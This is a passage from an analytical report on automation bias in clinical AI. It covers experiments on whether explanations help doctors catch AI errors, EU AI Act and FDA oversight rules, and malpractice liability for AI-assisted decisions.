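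Yan and colleagues had three physicians compare outputs from OpenAI's o3 model with its tools, the same model without them, and the older GPT-4o on 315 cases. The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84.1% of cases. They also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and the researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance. The physicians ranked first 23.9% of the wrong answers from the version with tools and 27.4% of those from the version without.

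A difference of 3.5 points could be due to chance. Tools had a much larger effect on how the physicians judged correct answers. They failed to rank a correct answer first in 4.6% of cases when it came from the version with tools, compared with 52.9% for the version without. Overall, they misjudged 50 fewer answers from the version with tools, and correct answers accounted for 32 of those 50.

The rankings are also weak evidence of what the physicians would have done with a patient. Physicians had to rank one answer first in every case, even when all three were wrong. This must have happened often, since the version with tools gave the right answer in only 34.9% of cases. Yan and colleagues chose an older model because newer ones hide many of these steps from the user, so doctors may now have less to check than the physicians in the study did.

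### Seeing the AI first

The skin study also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Half judged each photograph before seeing the suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion immediately, then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. The two orders produced about the same final accuracy for both laypeople and physicians.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless call their results clear evidence for having clinicians answer first. They base this on the number of deferential participants, which was higher in most groups that saw the AI first. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among physicians who read a language model's explanation. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to roughly four people. The count also has the flaw already described. Among laypeople, the average increase was 8.4 points, which could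 be due to chance.

In the mammography study, making their own reading before seeing the AI's recommendation gave radiologists little protection against its errors. Without heatmaps, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations when they saw the recommendation before making a reading. When they made their own reading first, they changed a correct reading to match the altered recommendation in 33.9% of cases. Heatmaps cut the second figure to 17.2% and reduced the first by about as much. Recording a doctor's answer before she sees the AI's gives an auditor a useful record of her own judgement, but she may still change her answer to match the AI's.

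These findings are consistent with the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians' overall scores differed little whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's output. Answering first may still preserve skill or help with certain kinds of error, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it reliably prevents automation bias, with or without explanations.

### Why the results differ

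The table compares what happened to wrong advice in the experiments that separated it from right advice.

| Task and participants | Explanation | Wrong advice without the explanation | Wrong advice with the explanation | What else could account for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 457 hospital clinicians | Heatmap | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points | Accuracy did not recover | Too few cases to learn the model's habits |
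| Mammograms, 6 radiologists | Heatmap | Followed 36.1% | Followed 17.8% | Heatmaps always came last |
| Moles, 623 laypeople | Written explanation | Accuracy fell by 14.6 points | Accuracy fell by 21.1 points | A confident tone in the text |
| Skin conditions, 153 physicians | Written explanation | Little change in accuracy | Little change in accuracy | Few right answers to lose |
| CT and MRI cases, 101 radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | Followed 30.6% | Followed 30.4% | The model was wrong about different cases |

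The same type of heatmap could fail with chest X-rays and succeed with mammograms if the AI's error was easier to see in the mammograms. When a mammogram heatmap shows a bright patch over a mass, a radiologist can see that it contradicts a reassuring recommendation without knowing how the model works. A bright patch over the ribs on a chest X-ray contradicts a diagnosis of pneumonia only if the clinician treats the patch as evidence about the model. The mistake in the asthma example is even easier to find because the explanation includes a fact that the doctor can look up.

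Skill at the task probably matters too. The breast radiologists were judging the kind of image they read every day. The clinicians in the chest X-ray study treat patients with respiratory failure but do not specialise in reading X-rays, so they had less expertise to weigh against the model's output. A professional title is a poor guide to this kind of skill, since the sonographers knew ultrasound very well but had never been trained for the task the researchers gave them.

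Persuasive writing seems most dangerous for people who can't judge its content. It led laypeople to follow more wrong advice but barely changed how often experienced radiologists did. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that step-by-step text makes a model seem like an expert worth deferring to because it looks like human thought. They want developers and trainers to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. They report no experiment, and they accept that such text does not always increase deference. The results for laypeople support their concern. For radiologists, following their recommendation would sacrifice an apparent increase in how often they accept right advice, while barely changing how often they accept wrong advice.

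None of these experiments varied the visibility of the error, the skill of the user and the style of the explanation while keeping everything else the same, so conclusions drawn from comparing them are reasonable guesses. The comparison does suggest that developers should aim for explanations that mention something the clinician can verify and would recognise as a mistake if it were wrong.

### Explained outputs and checked outputs

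Premise 4 of the argument for explainability is that explainable systems give clinicians the knowledge they need to justify a decision. The argument also depends on clinicians taking in this knowledge and acting on it. In the chest X-ray study, 226 clinicians had evidence of the model's bias on the screen, but they did not check the model's outputs, and the evidence did not protect their patients.

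Part of the problem is that explanations take time to read. The step-by-step explanations the radiologists saw averaged 189 words, which takes about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The doctor in the screening example had 30 seconds for each patient. Even if she read the explanation for every alarm, an explanation could help the 5 missed patients only by making her doubt a normal result she had barely looked at.

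Adding explanations to an AI can make a clinician look more blameworthy for missing its errors without making her any better at catching them. This puts her in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for the system's failure. Ignorance does not excuse a doctor who is at fault for it, and a doctor who ignored a heatmap seems to be at fault. A hospital could say that it gave her everything she needed to catch the error. But if hundreds of comparable clinicians failed to use the same kind of heatmap, her failure is stronger evidence of a problem with the heatmap than of a problem with her.

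A developer who claims that explanations make a system safe to supervise should therefore have to show that they do. The test would involve the clinicians who will use the system and errors it really makes, and it would count wrong outputs accepted and right outputs rejected separately. These experiments are a good reason for the FUTURE-AI consortium to grade such testing as "highly recommended" instead of "recommended".

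A patient may still have a right to know why a model ranked one treatment above another, even if the explanation doesn't help her doctor find mistakes. But most patients are laypeople, and in the experiment with laypeople, a fluent explanation made participants more likely to accept a wrong answer. Consent based on such an explanation is less informed than it appears. Before a doctor passes on a language model's reasons to a patient, she should check them against the record and leave out any she would not be willing to defend herself.

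## What regulators and professional bodies require of human oversight

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States both rely on clinicians to catch an AI's errors. EU law adds human oversight to the requirements for software it already treats as risky. US law treats a clinician's ability to review a recommendation as a reason to exempt the software from medical device regulation. Professional bodies expect clinicians to justify what they do with the software's advice.

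### How the EU's AI Act covers medical devices

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it falls under a product safety law, such as the Medical Device Regulation, that requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Medical Device Regulation requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a classifier for X-rays or bone marrow cells would normally be high-risk. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare.

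In the EU, the manufacturer of an AI medical device has to comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as claimed, and measures to reduce user errors. The AI Act adds requirements on training data, instructions, logs and human oversight. Manufacturers can combine the paperwork for the two laws.

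In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to loosen this arrangement as part of a device law reform intended to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). According to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School, AI devices would have stayed within the Act's scope but been exempt from its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could have added specific rules later. The Parliament also favoured moving the AI requirements into device law. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and the industry association MedTech Europe reports that the Council prevailed. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, dates the agreement to 7 May 2026.

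The Omnibus, the law that changed the AI Act's timetable, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the high-risk requirements now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market, which generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore be using software in 2029 that has never had to meet the Act's oversight requirements.

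The Commission may also limit those requirements before they apply. The Omnibus requires it to specify, by 2 August 2027, which of them it can limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection. This power covers Articles 13 (transparency) and 14 (oversight), but not Article 26 (the duties of hospitals and other users).

On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform of device law by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both device law and the AI Act, but wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks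 for patients. The full Parliament is due to vote in mid-December, and negotiations with the Council would follow.

### What developers must disclose and design

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. A hospital is usually a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect it. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of patients. For software like the sepsis model that underestimated the risk to a patient on a beta-blocker, the instructions should warn that drugs that slow the heart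 can make the score misleading.

But the provider has to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so an opaque model with good instructions can comply. EU lawmakers mainly asked for information on how often the model is wrong and for which patients. They did not adopt the premise that doctors can justify relying on an output only if they know why the system gave it, and critics of that premise want the same information about errors.

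The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any given case. They must also be able to stop the system, which matters much more for software that acts on its own than for a classifier whose result a doctor can simply ignore.

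Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" that people tend to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions, as clinical decision support does. This is a modest requirement, which a provider could arguably meet with a paragraph in the manual. The experiments give little reason to expect that such a paragraph would protect patients. Learning about the bias helped people in a flight simulator, but 20 hours of AI training did not make the physicians in the Pakistani trial immune to planted errors.

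Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making providers responsible for awareness of automation bias when the bias also depends on the setting in which people work, which the deployer controls. They question whether the law should require awareness instead of regulating the bias directly, and propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

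Article 14 prescribes a particular check for one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely by their biometric data, such as by picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify the result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For medical software, Article 14 doesn't require even one person to form a judgement before seeing the output. Lawmakers had good reason not to require two readers everywhere, since that would double the reading time. But they could have required a second reader for a few irreversible decisions, such as removing an organ, with much less extra work.

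### What hospitals must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers patients even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

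Article 26 addresses what a clinician needs in order to be responsible more directly than Article 14 does, because her authority and support come from her employer. But it doesn't mention time. A doctor with thirty seconds per scan has almost no opportunity to use her full authority to reject results. Regulators might be able to treat adequate time as part of the "necessary support", and I think they should be able to. A hospital would reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources.

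Hospitals that control the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months. These logs record what the system did, but the Act doesn't expressly require a record of what the doctor decided. Without both records, nobody can count how many wrong outputs doctors accepted or how many right ones they rejected. The FUTURE-AI consortium asks for both the system's outputs and the doctors' decisions to be logged.

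### What patients can ask

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision is based on a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the right applies only where other EU law, mainly data protection law, doesn't already provide one. The right under that law covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it seldom applies when a doctor makes the decision.

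Limiting the right to an explanation to Annex III systems is hard to defend on medical grounds. In an EU hospital, the woman whose sepsis the triage software missed could demand an explanation, because Annex III includes emergency triage. A patient whose radiologist deferred to an AI and missed a tumour could not, because an X-ray classifier is high-risk only as a medical device. Yet both patients were harmed because a doctor acted too late after a reassuring output. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them has the same limit, so the second patient might never learn that an AI was used.

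Even the woman with sepsis would be entitled only to an account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The hospital wouldn't have to explain how the model arrived at her low score.

### The American exemption

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption in guidance that it revised in January 2026, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the law sets four criteria, and software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

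1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend them to be the main basis for a decision about a patient.

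Criterion 4 is the American counterpart of the demand for explainability, but it works as an incentive, because a developer whose software meets all four criteria can sell it without first showing the FDA that it is accurate. According to the CITI Program, a training organisation, the more a tool resembles a black box to the clinician, the more likely the FDA is to regulate it. Developers should disclose what data they used, whether the data represent the intended patients, how well the software performed in clinical validation, and its known limitations. The output should show which facts about the patient the software used and which were missing. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* adds that the FDA wants plain language and no information overload.

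Two hypothetical products show how the criteria work. One compares an atrial fibrillation patient's record with a published guideline and lists the blood thinners the guideline allows, alongside the option of taking none. The other is an opaque model that estimates an emergency patient's risk of sepsis in the next few hours.

| Criterion | Blood thinner software | Sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met: it uses diagnoses, test results and single blood pressure readings | Met if staff enter one set of measurements, but not if the model reads a heart monitor continuously |
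| 2. Medical information | Met | Probably met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Met: it offers the doctor several options | Doubtful: it predicts an urgent event and may determine who sees a doctor first |
| 4. Independent review | Met if it shows the guideline and the facts it used | Not met: staff can't see why the risk is low and have little time to find out |

The blood thinner software is probably exempt. A user who knows that the patient often falls can see that the software did not account for this and decide differently. The sepsis model is almost certainly a device. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists continuous measurements, near-term predictions and emergencies among the features that generally keep software under FDA oversight, but does not count vital signs from a single visit as a "pattern". An X-ray classifier fails criterion 1 even if it is interpretable, so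 it is also a device.

### Urgent decisions and single answers

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed criterion 3. An article in the National Law Review reports that the agency has removed most of this language and now considers urgency and the level of automation under criterion 4. At least one passage still contains the old rule, perhaps by oversight. This may be why JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* describes time-critical software as still subject to regulation. Until the FDA corrects the passage, a cautious developer will assume that such software is regulated.

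The FDA's reason, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026*, is that automation bias is more likely when clinicians don't have enough time to consider other information. The experiment with pathologists partly supports this, because time pressure moved their estimates closer to the AI's but did not lead to more harmful switches. But doctors can be short of time without an emergency, for example if a hospital allows thirty seconds per decision when using software that was designed for unhurried ones.

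The FDA also relaxed its preference for software that offers several options. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, though ArentFox Schiff notes that the guidance doesn't define when that is the case. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when the AI listed five diagnoses than when it gave one. The cases differed, but the result doesn't support the assumption behind the old preference, that a choice of options makes doctors think and so protects patients.

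Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* suggests that some of the FDA's new examples could affect language models that summarise records. Criterion 4 is hard to apply to such models. If the "basis" of a recommendation is whatever produced it, language models fail, because the reasons they write don't reliably reflect how they reached it. If the basis is an argument that a doctor can check, such as a guideline and the patient's kidney tests, many could pass. The second reading fits the purpose of the criterion better, since a doctor can judge such an argument independently of the model, but it would also exempt software whose mistakes doctors often miss.

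### Rules of professional conduct

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its April 2024 guidance holds doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI's recommendation. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be able to give a reason, because following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from a recommendation should document why. Even when the model is opaque, the federation expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output.

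A doctor may be unable to meet that last expectation honestly, because she can repeat a model's written reasons to a board or a patient but usually can't know whether they are true. She could more honestly report how often the model is right for similar patients and why its advice suited this one. The duty to document departures from the AI's advice makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Boards could correct this by asking for a brief written reason whether the doctor agrees or disagrees, when a decision has serious consequences.

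The UK's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with digital tools, and also requires them to act when poor equipment, policies or systems put patients at risk. A doctor who has six seconds for each scan that triggers no alarm therefore has a professional duty to report the workload.

The American Medical Association, which lobbies lawmakers on doctors' behalf but can't discipline them, called in June 2025 for clinical AI to be explainable. It wants an independent body, rather than the developer, to judge whether a tool is explainable. It also warned against treating explainability as a substitute for other evidence of safety, such as randomised trials. The chest X-ray experiment supports that warning, since heatmaps did not restore the accuracy that clinicians lost when using a biased model.

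English hospitals already keep safety files that could hold evidence about explanations. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use their software, require a hazard log and a written case that the software is acceptably safe. A clinician, the clinical safety officer, oversees the work. The log for a sepsis model could list the hazard that staff will trust a low score in a patient whose heart rate is misleading. If the manufacturer proposed to reduce this hazard by displaying the features behind each score, the safety officer could ask whether nurses who saw the display recognised sepsis in more of these patients.

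### Evidence that oversight works

The AI Act leaves room for disagreement about whether a provider must show that oversight works. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Article 9 requires providers to test whether a system meets the Act's requirements, using measures and thresholds they set in advance. Together, these articles could oblige a provider to show that clinicians catch enough of a system's errors.

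But the specific duties in Article 14 cover only what overseers are able to do. The provider must assess in its technical file which oversight measures the system needs, and could do so without observing any clinicians. In the screening example, a doctor who could override any result but accepted all 1,000 would meet this weaker standard, and all 100 errors would get through. Providers have a financial reason to adopt the weaker reading unless regulators or technical standards rule it out.

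Lawmakers seem to have prescribed no single method of oversight partly because the same articles of the Act cover hiring, border control and medicine. The articles therefore require oversight to suit each system's risks, autonomy and context. They also treat oversight as protection against risks that remain after other safeguards, and let deployers organise their own staff. These are good reasons to let providers and hospitals choose their methods, but both should still have to measure the results. Providers already set their own thresholds when they test a system, and could also set one for how well the system and its users perform together.

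In the US, FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the 2026 revision of the agency's guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency kept many of its existing policies. A second article in the National Law Review notes that the guidance isn't binding. The agency couldn't demand evidence about exempt software anyway, because Congress excluded it from the definition of a device. The exemption depends on whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation and on how the developer intends them to use it, not on whether they actually review that basis.

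The FDA has asked for evidence about the users of some software that remains a device. Manufacturers of radiology software that marks suspicious areas have had to run reader studies, which compare doctors' accuracy with and without the software. Tests of oversight should assess the doctor and the software together, as these studies do. But average accuracy can rise even if doctors become less accurate on cases the software gets wrong, as laypeople did in the skin cancer experiment. Manufacturers could check for this by reporting results separately for cases the software gets right and wrong, often without running a new study.

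## Who is liable when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient

A patient harmed by an AI error that a doctor missed may need money to cover further treatment and lost wages. Whoever is liable has to pay it, even if they deserve no moral blame. Most patients who seek compensation for poor care sue for negligence. Courts have decided very few negligence cases involving AI, so lawyers' statements about the liability of doctors who use it are mostly predictions.

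### Negligence and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. Doctors clearly owe their patients this duty, so the dispute is usually about the breach. The court compares what the doctor did with the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have given in the same circumstances. A bad result doesn't prove a breach, because it can also follow competent care.

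Courts have traditionally looked at what doctors customarily do. In England, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support her decision, unless the judge finds that opinion illogical. American courts may now move further from custom. In May 2024, the American Law Institute, whose legal summaries influence many judges, approved a summary of malpractice law that invites courts to consider evidence-based guidelines even where common practice falls short of them (Medical Economics, *The new malpractice frontier*, 2025).

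AI could therefore become part of the standard of care in two ways. Most doctors in a field might come to use it, or the evidence for it might become so strong that a reasonable doctor would use it even if her colleagues didn't. The law professor David Simon told Medical Economics that he expects this to happen gradually, in some subspecialties before others. Professional societies could influence the change by evaluating algorithms for their field, and HealthExec passes on advice that doctors should encourage them to do so. A lawyer could later cite such an evaluation as evidence of what a reasonable doctor would have done.

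A claim can fail even when the doctor clearly made a mistake, because the claimant must also prove that the mistake caused the harm. In the case of the radiologist who deferred to an AI and didn't recommend a biopsy, many courts would ask whether earlier treatment would more likely than not have saved the patient. If the chance of a cure was 70%, the family can recover full compensation, but at 40% they may recover nothing, although some American states award a sum for the lost chance. A claim against the AI's developer also depends on whether the radiologist would have recommended the biopsy without the AI. A record of his opinion from before he saw the output would help to establish this.

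### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019) worked out when an American doctor would probably be liable, depending on whether the AI recommended standard care, whether its advice was right, and whether the doctor followed it.

Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 mg. An AI recommends either 10 mg, which is standard care, or 5 mg, which is not. The doctor gives one of these doses, and the wrong one would harm the patient.

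| AI recommends | Patient needs | Doctor gives | Harm? | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg (follows) | No | No |
| 10 mg | 10 mg | 5 mg (rejects) | Yes | Yes |
| 10 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg (follows) | Yes | No |
| 10 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg (rejects) | No | No |
| 5 mg | 5 mg | 5 mg (follows) | No | No |
| 5 mg | 5 mg | 10 mg (rejects) | Yes | No |
| 5 mg | 10 mg | 5 mg (follows) | Yes | Yes |
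| 5 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg (rejects) | No | No |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight combinations, and in both she gave the non-standard dose to a patient who needed the standard one. The AI's recommendation doesn't affect her liability. A doctor who always gives the standard 10 mg dose is never liable, even when that dose harms patients.

This can give doctors a legal reason to ignore good advice. Suppose the AI recommends a nonstandard dose of 5 mg for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who follows it every time harms 10 patients and could be liable to all 10. A doctor who gives everyone the standard dose harms 90 patients and is liable to none of them. Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude that the legally safest way for a doctor to use AI is to confirm what she already planned to do. But AI advice can't improve her patients' care if it only confirms her plans.

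The incentive lasts only as long as the standard of care stays the same. If doctors came to accept the AI's dosing as better than the old rule, giving everyone 10 mg could be a breach. Before that, there may be an awkward period when the evidence already favours the AI but most doctors still follow the old rule.

The table also fits treatments better than diagnoses, because a drug may have a standard dose, while the only standard for an X-ray is that it be read carefully. The radiologist who deferred to the AI could be liable if comparable radiologists would have acted on their own suspicion. He would have a better defence if most radiologists like him deferred to the same system, though a court could still find that common practice unreasonable.

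### What mock jurors decide

In American malpractice trials, lay jurors usually decide whether a doctor met the standard of care, and they may not reason as the table assumes. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version, and participants judged the doctor's decision.

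When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it, which is consistent with the table. According to the table, a doctor who rejects advice to provide non-standard care is safe from liability. But participants gave doctors no comparable credit for rejecting such advice and providing standard care. They seem to have considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues infer that the law may discourage the use of AI less than people had feared.

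In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 participants and a cancer for the other 682. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. Some also learned how often disease is present when the AI reports nothing, or how often its alarms are false. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

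| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody used AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, plus how often it misses disease | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, plus how often its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Support for the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points lower in the brain bleed case and 13.5 points lower in the cancer case when she disagreed with a correct AI than when she used no AI. When she and the AI agreed, her support was only 6.3 and 1.7 points higher than with no AI, and with about 130 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. So disagreeing with an AI hurts a radiologist in court more than agreeing with it helps her. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) similarly reports that such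 doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

The risk of being sued gives a doctor a reason to follow every alarm. Most alarms in the screening example are false, but healthy patients have no reason to sue when she dismisses an alarm and spares them further tests. A case reaches a jury when the computer found a cancer and she dismissed the alarm. If she protects herself by sending every flagged patient for tests, her review no longer filters out false alarms.

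Telling jurors how often the alarms are false removed the disadvantage in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, it reduced support for the patient by only 5.6 points, which could be due to chance. A doctor's lawyer can cite how often the alarms are false only if someone has measured it, so a hospital that records this also helps its doctors defend reasonable disagreement with the AI.

Unlike real jurors, participants in both experiments read short case descriptions without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Parties also settle many claims before trial, though what they accept depends partly on what they think a jury would do. In England, judges decide these cases without a jury, so the figures are a poorer guide there.

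Simon, the law professor, is less worried about AI outputs as evidence. He told Medical Economics that an output could prove what a doctor should have done only if the AI were the standard of care, and that people are very sceptical of diagnoses made by robots. His second point is compatible with the experiment, because people can distrust a machine's diagnosis beforehand and still blame a doctor for not following it once they know it was right.

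A doctor who receives non-standard advice from an AI has no clearly safe choice. She has departed from standard care if she follows the advice and it is wrong, but jurors may blame her if she rejects it and it was right. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* describes a JAMA Health Forum brief that calls doctors' position "no-win", since they answer for AI-assisted decisions they may not fully understand. Medical Economics advises doctors to record why they disagreed with an AI, which the Federation of State Medical Boards already expects.

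### Clinicians as liability sinks

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024), Tom Lawton and colleagues argue that clinicians may absorb liability for an AI's mistakes as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer chip. The system makes a recommendation, and the clinician only checks that it looks sensible. Because she makes the final decision, the law treats it as hers even if she had little practical control over it, which makes the liability sink the legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone.

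Under the learned intermediary doctrine in American law, the manufacturer of a drug or device generally has to warn the doctor of its risks, not the patient. If that warning was adequate, a patient who says that nobody warned him has to bring the claim against the doctor. The doctrine makes sense for a drug whose side effects a doctor can explain. It is harder to defend for an opaque model if the manufacturer's warning amounts to "use your clinical judgement", because that doesn't help the doctor recognise the patients for whom the model fails.

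In focus groups held by Gerke's team, 18 American and European surgeons generally accepted that they would remain ultimately responsible when they used AI. Most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability without a clear defect. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that physicians bear the biggest risk.

The metaphor exaggerates what individual clinicians pay, because hospitals often pay for their employees' negligence and insurers usually cover doctors who work for themselves. A claim can still damage a doctor's career, and American insurers must report malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals check before hiring. Insurance cover may also narrow. Srivastava's company has no exclusion for AI, but she reports that some insurers limit cover to FDA-approved uses for practices that rely heavily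 on AI. A doctor who uses a general chatbot for a diagnosis might therefore not be covered.

Lawton and colleagues suggest that developers could build systems that give doctors and patients information instead of a recommendation to approve. A doctor might see how similar patients fared on each treatment and discuss the options with her patient. This would give her more control over the decision, but wrong information could mislead her as easily as a wrong recommendation. The patient would therefore still need a way to claim against the developer.

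### Suing the developer or the hospital

Patients have won compensation from device manufacturers before. Medical Economics gives the example of Philips, which recalled millions of breathing machines in 2021 because their foam was breaking down. Doctors had recommended the machines, but Philips was liable because the machines were defective.

A defect in an AI model is harder to prove than a physical defect such as crumbling foam. According to Medical Brief, Cohen, who co-wrote a later report on AI in healthcare, said that patients could struggle to learn how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or show that the AI caused the harm. American courts often expect evidence of an alternative design in design-defect claims. An engineer can sketch a better seat belt buckle, but a patient's expert might have to train a better neural network, using data that only the developer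 has.

Even if an expert builds a model that would have detected the patient's tumour, the developer can reply that the new model misses other tumours that the original would have found. The patient would then have to show that the new model is better overall, not only for him. The developer can also argue that the doctor saw the scan and should have caught the error herself.

Federal regulation can also be an obstacle, because FDA approval blocks some state-law claims against device makers. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether this protection extends to devices authorised through De Novo review, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The case didn't involve AI, but Medical Economics notes that many AI devices reach the market the same way.

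Contracts can shift whatever liability remains. A licence may state that the doctor makes all medical decisions, which supports the developer's argument that the software did not cause the harm. An indemnification clause goes further and requires one party to cover the other's losses. If a patient wins $1 million from a developer that the hospital has agreed to indemnify, the hospital pays, even if the error lay entirely in the model. The developer therefore has less financial reason to prevent future errors.

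The hospital may also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it bought a model without checking that it worked for local patients. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by a technology company, cites an outside test in which the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared the model, so hospitals were the only check on it before it was used on patients. A hospital that kept using such a model after the test, without testing it on its own patients, would struggle to argue that it had no warning.

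AI that writes clinical notes raises the same problem. Gerke et al. (2025) point out that current transcription tools do not count as medical devices in the US, so parties other than the FDA are responsible for ensuring their safety. A note that leaves out an allergy could harm a patient months later, when a different doctor relies on it.

### The few decided cases

In October 2025, Srivastava said that there had been no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim, but there have been cases about less advanced software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case that reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023 and involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, an arrangement that guidelines on trustworthy AI call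 for to protect patients.

Newer lawsuits concern TruDi, a navigation system made by Acclarent that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's nose and sinuses. The company announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. According to *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة*, an article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, two patients had strokes after surgeons using TruDi injured an artery that supplies the brain. One patient claims the system showed the instruments in the wrong place. Acclarent's owner says no evidence links the AI to the injuries.

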